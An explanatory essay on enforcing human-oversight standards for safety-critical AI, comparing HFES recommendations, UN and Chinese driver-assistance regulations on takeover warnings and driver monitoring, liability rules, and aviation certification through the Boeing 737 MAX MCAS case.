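# Binding standards and liability rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems

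## The safety recommendations and the legal means of enforcing them

Human oversight of an AI system means supervision by a person who can understand the running system, correct it and stop it. Examples are a driver supervising a car that steers itself, a pilot monitoring an autopilot, and a clinician checking a dose proposed by software. Oversight matters most for safety-critical AI, meaning AI whose failure can kill or injure people, because machine-learning components make mistakes far more often than safety engineers accept. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, engineers commonly allow a safety-critical system an error rate of about one in a billion, while the leading image-recognition program it cites classified 97% of test images correctly. The extra errors have to be caught some other way, very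 often by a person.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have documented for more than 40 years how human oversight of automated systems goes wrong. Their fairly settled advice is to test the system with the people who will use it, warn them in time, give the system a safe state to fall back to, and train whoever is in charge. Companies don't have to follow this advice unless a legislature, regulator, court or large customer attaches a consequence to ignoring it. People who accept all of these recommendations still disagree about who should be held responsible for them, and whether they should be enforced before or after an accident.

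### The HFES statement

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association of more than 3,000 psychologists, engineers and other specialists, put the advice into eleven recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. Its *Advocacy and Public Policy* page dates the statement to October 2023 and lists it among the positions its Executive Council has approved. HFES sent the same recommendations to the US government as *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025), adding an opening on the commercial rewards of designing around users. By 2026 its tone was sharper, and in *The AI Danger In the Making* it urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless the AI had safeguards for human oversight and had passed careful testing.

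In 2023, HFES argued that little data supports developers' frequent claim that AI will improve safety by removing human error. Decades of research indicate that automation introduces new errors, because designers expect people to compensate for whatever the machine cannot do. People are badly placed to do this because they often cannot tell when a system is operating outside the conditions it was trained for, and sometimes the developers cannot tell either. People also don't provide an independent second opinion, because they anchor on the system's recommendation before looking for evidence for or against it. An error in the AI therefore tends to bias their judgement too. HFES concludes that designers must build for the people who will actually operate the system, and that it is wrong to hold operators accountable for a system whose limits they cannot see.

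Four of the eleven recommendations cover all AI and seven cover safety-critical uses. Six bear directly on oversight.

In Recommendation 7, HFES calls for testing in realistic conditions with representative users. The trials must show that operators can notice when the AI is performing badly and safely take control in time to avoid an accident, allowing for low vigilance and distraction by other tasks. A trial with alert, well-briefed volunteers would not meet this standard. HFES also wants the person and the system together to be at least as safe as manual operation, including when the automation fails.

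Recommendation 8 requires the interface to give operators "salient and timely alerts" when they have to intervene to maintain safety, or when control passes from the automation back to them. Recommendation 9 requires a system used in any potentially harmful operation to revert to a safe state when it cannot perform properly. HFES adds that a system should take less risk when it is uncertain. The safe state for a car may be a controlled stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so each industry needs its own definition of a safe state.

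Recommendation 10 makes the developer responsible for training, which must cover what the system can and cannot do and how it behaves. HFES wants the training renewed with every software update, because an update delivered over the internet can change the system's behaviour and leave the operator with a wrong understanding of it. Read literally, this would require training after every minor bug fix, but at the end of its explanation HFES asks only for follow-on training for updates that affect behaviour and control.

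Under Recommendation 4, which is a single sentence, developers "shall assume liability for the performance of their systems". This applies to all AI, whether or not it is safety-critical. HFES does not specify whether an injured person would have to prove a defect, or what share of liability would fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Recommendation 11 would require systems with no human operator, such as driverless cars, to pass a certification process, using test data that shows they are at least as safe as "experienced, unimpaired humans". This is a stricter standard than average driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or newly licensed.

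### Automation bias and the slow takeover

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its two usual forms. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the system. Prescribing software can produce both. A doctor may overlook a dangerous dose because no warning appeared, or act on a false warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software.

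*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This creates a difficulty for recommendation 8, because an alert is itself an automated cue. Operators who learn that the alerts are reliable have less reason to keep looking when no alert appears, so a failure to alert them does more damage.

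Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. HFES cites that review in support of testing with inattentive users. The review is harder to reconcile with recommendation 10. Training can correct false beliefs about what a system can do, which Kahn and colleagues regard as a significant contributor to harm, but it does not restore attention that has drifted. More recent evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the finding to AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The effect appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, and the law can alter accountability, at least in principle.

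Drifting attention also explains why a person who only monitors is slow to take over. People find it hard to keep watching when little happens, and their thoughts wander during long, easy, monotonous tasks. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partly automated cars, describes drivers who have temporarily stopped both controlling and monitoring the car as "out of the loop". When the system signals such drivers to resume control, known as a takeover request, they have to drop whatever else they are doing and rebuild their situation awareness. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes this as perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Drivers can make a sensible decision only after they have done this.

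Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on how long drivers take to resume control. One analysis of 520 takeover cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a time limit based on the average driver will leave many people without enough time. The time drivers need to regain conscious control varies from one situation to another, while the time they need to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, changes little.

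### The levels of driving automation

Most examples in this field involve cars, and the standard terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives and the human must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells buyers that Level 3 is not widely available and that Levels 4 and 5 are not for sale to consumers. A system's level depends on its design rather than on what the person does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The levels are descriptive, and SAE International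 states that its document imposes no requirements. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 determines what warning an operator can expect before having to take over. In *Levels of Automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, expects a Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

### The legal instruments

A statutory requirement is a duty that a legislature writes into law or authorizes a regulator to set. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation prescribes vehicle safety standards. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022), each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and "be stated in objective terms". The chapter also bans the sale of vehicles that do not comply and provides for certification of compliance. Manufacturers test and certify their own vehicles.

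Under type approval, as in the European Union's vehicle regulation (2024), an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The stage at which regulators get involved varies even within one country. The National Academies committee notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often does so near the end.

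Conformity assessment is the broader term for showing that a product meets legal requirements, whether the developer or an outside body does it. It usually relies on technical standards, which experts agree on by consensus. These standards are voluntary until a law gives them weight, as the EU AI Act does for AI systems it calls high-risk. Standards are quicker to revise than regulations, though the National Academies committee calls neither process "particularly rapid or efficient".

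A recall makes a manufacturer repair products that customers already own. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after NHTSA found that the design of its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Kahn and colleagues describe the remedy as a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training, only a text summary that they could ignore, so the recall would have breached recommendation 10. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation that covered the update.

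A purchasing condition is a term a customer writes into a contract. A big buyer such as a defence ministry can impose one without waiting for legislation, but the condition binds only companies that want the business. Such conditions can also weaken safeguards. HFES complains in its 2026 statement that the US government pressed the AI developer Anthropic to allow military use of its AI without constraints, and that the company lost its government contracts when it resisted.

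Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. In negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. Many courts then apply comparative fault, which divides the damages according to each party's share of blame, as a Miami jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver who had Autopilot switched on. A lawyer can offer a safety recommendation as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if no statute requires developers to follow it.

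### What "timely alerts" would need

A Level 3 car on a motorway might reach roadworks that its software cannot handle, issue a takeover request, and leave its lane a second later while the driver is still watching a film. Nobody can tell from the wording of HFES's recommendation 8 whether anyone has broken a rule. To make that clear, a rule has to specify who has the duty, a measurable threshold, the proof required and the sanction.

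The grammatical subject of recommendation 8 is "the user interface", but an authority can fine only a person or an organization. The carmaker is the obvious party to hold responsible, though another company may have written the driving software, and a fleet owner may have delayed the update that improved the alerts. A rule has to assign the duty to one of them or divide it among them.

"Timely" then needs a number. In the road tests behind *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, one car issued its takeover request on average 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A manufacturer could call both alerts timely, although the average driver needs about five times as long. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems, sets a minimum of ten seconds, which both cars would fail if it applied to them. An American regulator would need a figure of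 this kind anyway to meet the requirement for objective terms. Choosing one is difficult because a longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when the margin becomes too long, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. "Salient" needs its own measure, such as a minimum loudness or a vibration in the seat.

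Seemingly technical choices about how to prove compliance determine who passes. The international standard measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving, which researchers interpret as either the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel or the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The choice can change the result for the same car. Simulator results can also differ substantially from those on the road. The rule must also specify which drivers take part, what they are doing when the alert comes, and whether the test is passed when the average driver copes or only when nearly all of them do. Recommendation 7 partly answers these questions by calling for representative and possibly distracted users, but it sets no pass mark.

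The last gap is that Recommendation 8 has no sanction, so a manufacturer that ignores it risks only criticism. A legislature could make the penalty refusal of approval, a ban on sale, a recall or a fine.

A rule with all four elements might require the manufacturer to provide an audible and visible request at least ten seconds before the system hands over control, to show in road trials that 95% of drivers who are busy with another task regain control without leaving the lane, and to withhold from sale any model that fails. An inspector could enforce this rule, but it is narrower than what HFES asked for. No system can give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle that appears two seconds ahead, or any notice of a failure it does not detect, so in those cases safety depends on the safe state in recommendation 9.

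Courts fill the same gaps in a different order. The claimant picks the defendant, expert witnesses argue over whether half a second was reasonable, and the sanction is damages. Nobody has to agree on a number beforehand, so developers don't know it when they design the car.

The other five recommendations do unevenly on the same check.

| HFES recommendation | Duty-holder | Threshold | Proof | Sanction |
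|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, liability | Developers | None | None | Damages, of unstated scope |
| 7, testing | None | Safe takeover in the time available | Realistic trials with representative users | None |
| 9, safe state | None | None | None | None |
| 10, training | Developers | Renewal at each update | Evidence that the training works on novices | None |
| 11, certification | None | At least as safe as experienced, unimpaired humans | Validation test data | No approval for use |

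Recommendation 11 comes closest to a working rule, but it applies only where there is no operator. Recommendation 2 is the only item in the statement that names an offence. HFES wants the law to treat fabricated text and images as fraud.

### Where the positions part

There are five positions on how to close these gaps. The first is to set fixed technical requirements like the ten-second one, as car-safety regulation does. The second is to require official approval before use, as is done for aircraft and weapons. The National Academies committee leans towards this position, calling for manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, in place of investigation after accidents. The third, represented by the EU AI Act, is to put general duties in the law and leave the detail to technical standards. The fourth, held by HFES and others, is to make developers liable. Their opponents hold the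 fifth, which is to keep responsibility with the operator and limit what developers owe.

All five leave some work to a human supervisor, and critics doubt that the supervisor can do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, that current designs of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) make oversight harder, and that long use of automation erodes the skills it requires. They want developers and deployers to support the overseer properly. The National Academies committee raises a stronger doubt in its report, observing that many safety-critical fields expect a system to prove its compliance without human intervention.

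The disagreement depends on three questions. The first is whether ordinary operators with good alerts and training take over reliably. If they do, detailed requirements for alerts are worth writing, and it is at least arguable to blame an operator who fails. If they don't, the effort should go into safe states and certification. The second is whether developers respond better to a rule they must satisfy before sale or to the prospect of damages afterwards. A rule specifies what to build but dates quickly, while liability can adapt as the technology changes but applies only after somebody is hurt. The third is whether anyone enforces the rules. A ten-second requirement does little if no authority tests for it, or if the penalty costs less than compliance.

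## The case for fixed technical requirements: driver assistance in cars

Car regulators have already turned much of the advice about attention and takeover into numerical requirements, including the ten-second minimum for takeover requests. United Nations vehicle rules also require a car that steers itself under supervision to warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. Where those rules apply, a manufacturer cannot sell the feature unless it shows an approval authority that the car gives this warning.

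A numerical requirement lets people settle most questions about compliance before anyone is hurt. While engineers can still change the design, they know when the alarm must sound, and a technician with a test track and a stopwatch can check the timing in a morning. Enforcement doesn't depend on an injured person finding a lawyer, and the regulator doesn't have to wait for a pattern of crashes, as NHTSA did before the Tesla recall. The rule also makes the manufacturer responsible for complying, and no company can treat refusal of approval as a running cost.

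Fixed requirements also help carmakers commercially. Drivers dislike being nagged, so a carmaker that fits a strict warning on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common limit removes that risk. Fixed requirements also protect manufacturers from new objections at the last minute, because the authority has to approve a vehicle that meets the listed requirements.

### Regulation 157: the car drives and the human waits

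*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The car steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver may do something else, such as watch a film on the car's own screen. The regulation therefore has to ensure that the driver is available to take back control, and that the car can handle the situation if the driver doesn't.

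The regulation requires the car to issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than one second. A driver who is belted in but asleep is harder to detect, so the car must presume that the driver is unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. These signs include blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, and the use of a control that only the driver operates. Without two such signs, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning, followed by a takeover request if the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds. Somebody absorbed in a film will pass this check easily, because it tests whether the driver could respond, not yet whether they are paying attention to the road.

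The timing of the request depends on its cause. For an event known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on its route, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. It must make the request as soon as it detects roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling off a lorry, or a failure that stops the system meeting the regulation.

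The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds it must become more insistent, and from then on it must include vibration unless the car is standing still. The car must also shut off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screen, but this requirement doesn't cover phones.

While waiting for the driver to respond, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless traffic forces it to. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin an automatic stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request started. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

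Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, judging by whether their eyes are mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or their head is turned towards the driving task. A driver can override the system more directly by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The attentiveness check partly meets what the human-factors researchers wanted, but it can confirm only where the driver is looking.

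HFES left each industry to define a safe state, and the regulation does so for cars with an automatic stop, which it calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and stops, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops where doing so reduces the risk most, which may be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. The regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during this manoeuvre. After the stop, the system stays off until the driver restarts the car.

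If a driver falls asleep just after giving the last two signs of availability, the car may take 30 seconds to presume the driver unavailable, warn for another 15 and then wait the minimum ten before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it travels about two kilometres in those 55 seconds with nobody awake at the wheel, which is tolerable only if the system can drive without the driver.

### What ten seconds covers at 130 km/h

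A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers about 361 metres during a ten-second request. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration) and about nine seconds. From the start of the request to standstill, the car travels roughly 524 metres in 19 seconds. At 60 km/h, the limit in the original version of the regulation, it would travel 201 metres.

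A car that holds its speed must therefore request that the driver take over more than half a kilometre before anything a map can show, such as its exit or the end of the divided road. It can make the request later if it slows down during the request, but must make it sooner if it brakes more gently.

A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches a load lying 200 metres ahead in five and a half seconds. Going by the takeover times that Liang and colleagues collected, an average driver would have resumed control by then, but the slowest would not. Whichever sort of driver is on board, the regulation requires the system to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle, a person or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres. If only harder braking than that can prevent a collision, the car must treat the situation as an emergency,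 in which it may brake as hard as it can or swerve.

The ten-second figure means that the system must either warn the driver of a situation some 500 metres ahead or handle it without the driver's help. Sensor range is therefore a legal matter. The manufacturer must base the maximum speed it declares on how far ahead the sensors can detect things, so a car with shorter-range sensors has to drive more slowly.

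The rules set numerical requirements only where engineering can meet them. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

### Regulation 171: the driver supervises and the car complains

Far more cars have Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise throughout. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has covered these driver control assistance systems since September 2024. The driver never hands over responsibility, so there is no ten-second grace period. The regulation's time limits instead set how long a driver can be inattentive before the car must warn them.

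The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It tracks where the driver is looking, and can use head position when the eyes aren't visible or when head position allows it to detect the lapse sooner. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car must give each warning within the time listed below, counted from when the driver's eyes leave the road or hands leave the wheel. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

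| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds (181 m) | 10 seconds (361 m) |
| Stronger request | 8 seconds (289 m) | 20 seconds (722 m) |
| Alert to take direct control | 13 seconds (469 m) | Not required |
| Automatic stop begins | 18 seconds (650 m) | 30 seconds (1,083 m) |

If the camera cannot confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, the first hands-on request must come after five seconds instead of ten, and the later steps also come earlier. The first hands-on request may be a picture on the display, but the stronger one must add sound or vibration. A manufacturer may skip stages or start with the most urgent one.

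A supervising driver can therefore lawfully look away for five seconds, or 181 metres of motorway, before the car reacts. Five seconds may well be a sensible compromise, since earlier alarms would go off at every glance towards a child in the back seat. But the system is not obliged to handle what happens in those 181 metres. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid, while under Regulation 171 a car that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to avoid or mitigate" it. UNECE explains that "shall" marks a requirement the system must always meet, and "shall aim to" marks one that circumstances may prevent it from meeting.

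The lockout is weaker than the warnings. The manufacturer must disable the system after prolonged inattention, at the latest when this has led to more than one automatic stop. A driver can therefore ignore every warning until the car begins to stop, do this again, and only then lose the feature. The lockout only has to last until the driver next switches the car off and on.

The regulation also leaves a gap on the timely alerts that HFES asked for. When a Level 2 car approaches a limit of its abilities, such as a stretch of road it can't interpret, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation specifies to the second when the car must respond to an inattentive driver, but it sets no figure for how much notice an attentive driver gets. That is left to the manufacturer's documents and the authority's judgement.

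### European warnings and the Chinese standard

The European Union has extended part of this approach to cars that cannot steer themselves. Its General Safety Regulation requires separate systems to warn drowsy and distracted drivers. The EU has phased in the equipment since 2022. According to *New cars* (2026), a notice from the French government's information service, Service-Public, the latest requirements apply to every new vehicle, not just newly approved models, from 7 July 2026. These systems only have to warn the driver, whereas the UN regulations require the car to be brought to a halt, but only when one of the systems they cover is switched on.

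China has gone furthest on training. Its final mandatory standard covers combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. According to Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* gives its number as GB 47955-2026 and reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such functions. According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), the standard's subjects include user instructions, user training, data recording and the interface with the driver. The standard applies to three types of system: basic systems that don't change lanes, basic systems that do, and systems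 that follow a navigation route.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's first draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), was open for comment from 17 September to 15 November 2025, according to SESEC, the European standards bodies' expert office in China. It required the car to establish whether the driver had completed training in the system, and to confirm that the driver had read and understood the instructions, before the system would switch on. Manufacturers would have to build these checks into the car, and providing a manual would not be enough.

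The draft's warning times match the UN ones almost exactly, including the five seconds for eyes and the extra five for hands when the camera detects that the driver is watching the road. The UN countdown to the automatic stop starts with the first stronger request, while the Chinese one could start with the later alert to take control, which would give a driver with eyes off the road 23 seconds instead of 18. The ministry also exempted the two basic types from the rule that triggers the stop. The draft's final alert was stricter because it had to combine light, sound and vibration, while the UN rule requires only a visual warning and one other signal.

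The Chinese texts have tougher lockout rules. The 2025 draft tests lockout by having a driver let the hands-off warning escalate three times within 30 minutes and then try to switch the system on again. A second version of the test does the same with closed eyes. According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), the draft as of April 2026 blocks reactivation for a set period after a single automatic stop caused by a disengaged driver, or after more than a fixed number of lapses. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that this draft gives manufacturers 13 months from the effective date for models seeking new approval and 25 months for models already approved, which would put full compliance in early 2029.

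### Where the UN rules apply, and the new one for driverless cars

Countries apply the UN regulations under a 1958 agreement that requires them to recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that satisfies one authority can sell in many markets. The UN treaty register lists 57 parties to Regulation 157. The European Union, Britain and Japan apply it. The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement. China writes its own mandatory standards, including a separate one for Levels 3 and 4 that TechNode reports will take effect on 1 July 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so they can sell a Level 2 or Level 3 car without approval under either UN regulation.

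On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for cars that need no driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the United States, China and Canada among the markets that support it, though manufacturers still self-certify their cars in the United States. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, record data, and monitor performance after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, which is close to the standard in HFES's recommendation 11.

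Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Timing a car's responses against a fixed limit cannot verify such an argument. For the most complex systems, regulators relied mainly on the manufacturer's own demonstration and an auditor's judgement of it. Fixed numbers suit the narrow question of how a car should interact with its human supervisor much better than the question of whether it drives well.

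### Frozen designs, bored drivers and untrained ones

Critics of fixed thresholds say they tie rules to the technology available when the rules were written. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel makes sense while a steering sensor is the best available evidence of attention, but less sense once a camera can track their eyes.

These two regulations show that fixed requirements can keep up with technology. The UN adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Two years later it adopted the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Regulation 171 already lets a camera postpone the hands-on request, and it reserves numbered paragraphs for future hands-off rules. It also lets manufacturers choose the sensors, because requirements for what a car must achieve go out of date more slowly than requirements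 for its parts.

If anything, the thresholds are too easy to change. In January 2026, sixteen months after Regulation 171 took effect, delegates to a UN working party endorsed changes that would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. Sixteen months is a short time to learn how millions of people behave with a new system. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, calls the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A further proposal that April, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow cars to travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The companies that have to meet the thresholds also help to set them. Internet Info Agency names Tesla, BYD, Xiaomi, BMW and a Huawei affiliate among the drafters of the Chinese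 standard. These companies know what sensors can do, and they have an obvious interest in where the thresholds are set.

The track tests are a more serious problem. For its inattention tests, the 2025 Chinese draft called for at least three adults with no glasses, hats, masks or noticeable facial hair. They drive along a straight road, typically at 60 km/h, and on cue let go of the wheel, shut their eyes, or do both, while somebody times the warnings. Each track test is run once. These conditions are very different from those of a tired commuter in sunglasses on a routine trip, and the drivers are far from the representative, possibly distracted users described in HFES's recommendation 7. Regulation 157 has a similar gap. Its provisions on the takeover request require "sufficient time" for a safe handover but don't specify what share of drivers must manage it.

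Supporters of fixed rules can reasonably reply that the track test only has to show that the clock works. Once approved, the same clock runs in every car on every journey, with the same time limits for a bored driver as for a test volunteer. Approval under Regulation 171 also involves drives on public roads and an audit of the manufacturer's documents, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars after sale. The monitoring alone would not be a sufficient reply, because the events it treats as safety-critical are collisions that injured someone or set off an airbag.

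The reply works for hands and eyes, but not for a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. UNECE's introduction to the regulation acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", and adds that drivers supervise less as the system gets better. A glance can also reset the timer, because the regulation accepts a return of the eyes to the road after as little as a fifth of a second. Manufacturers must have some strategy against drivers who keep looking away in short bursts, but the regulation doesn't specify one. Regulators have set limits on behaviour that a camera can detect, and a driver can meet them without supervising the system.

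Lawmakers have left the recommendation on training as advice more often than any other. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about the level of automation. It also requires them to provide free, plainly worded information about what the system can and cannot do, but nobody has to read it. UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material. This is because type approval applies to vehicles and the buyer is not a party to it.

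The Chinese draft avoids this problem by requiring drivers to complete the training before they can switch the system on, and an inspector can test that lock like any other feature. This is the best answer so far to the objection that fixed requirements cannot address the human part of the system, but it is limited. A driver can click through a lesson without understanding it, and a shared car has to identify who is driving. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, no lesson will stop a driver's attention from wandering either. But the car could also lock the system again whenever a software update changes how it behaves, until the driver has learned what is new, which would provide the follow-on training HFES asked for.

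## The case for official approval before use: aircraft and weapons

Type approval for a car does not cover the driver, but aviation authorities approve both the aircraft and the pilot. They certify an airliner's design, license pilots to fly that type, and decide what extra training a pilot needs to move from an older version to a newer one. The manufacturer has to explain what it expects the crew to do when something fails, and the authority can withhold the certificate if it finds the explanation unconvincing.

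The argument for requiring official approval before safety-critical AI is used is that the machine, the operator and the training must be judged together. An alarm that a trained pilot understands at once may mean nothing to a pilot who has never heard it, and even a clear alarm may be useless when five others are sounding. A fixed rule, such as a five-second limit on looking away, can't account for these differences, but experts can if they review the design, test results and training plan together before any passenger is on board.

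Approval is unreliable when the authority accepts bad assumptions about people, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How certification treats the pilot

A manufacturer that wants approval for an airliner lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be. As a rule of thumb, a major failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. The class therefore also determines how many sensors and backups the manufacturer has to fit.

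A failure's class also depends on how pilots are expected to respond, because a failure that the crew corrects within seconds does less harm than one that they don't notice. A manufacturer that can assume a quick and correct response can put the failure in a lower class and build a simpler system. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes four such assumptions that Boeing made: pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement of the controls, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized. Boeing took these assumptions from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance and applied them to all its models.

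US rules on alerts, which have been binding for years, are close to what HFES wants. They require alerts that tell the crew what is wrong and what to do, and that the crew can detect and understand under all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". Another rule, also binding for years, requires manufacturers to design systems and warnings to minimize crew errors.

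Under FAA guidance, the right response to an alert should appear in a checklist and be either taught in the training course or part of basic airmanship. Kahn and colleagues note that training pilots on a second type of aircraft is expensive, so pilots usually stay with one. An airline that already flies an older version of an aircraft therefore saves money if the authority decides that the new version needs little extra training.

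### The 737 MAX

Boeing derived the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it larger engines. In some conditions the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

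The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess the change in a simulator, and kept the "major" classification.

In those simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have and observed how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this in practice, so the pilots got none of the other alarms it would set off. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes a test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. According to the committee, federal guidance assumes that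 pilots respond in about four seconds.

Airline pilots weren't in a position to do better, because most didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS's extension to lower speeds. Kahn and colleagues observe that not telling pilots about the system probably also violated Boeing's own principle of designing for what pilots already know from training and experience.

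On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

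On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. After the problem recurred several times, the captain cut power to the stabilizer motor, restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again. The crew finished the flight trimming the stabilizer by hand.

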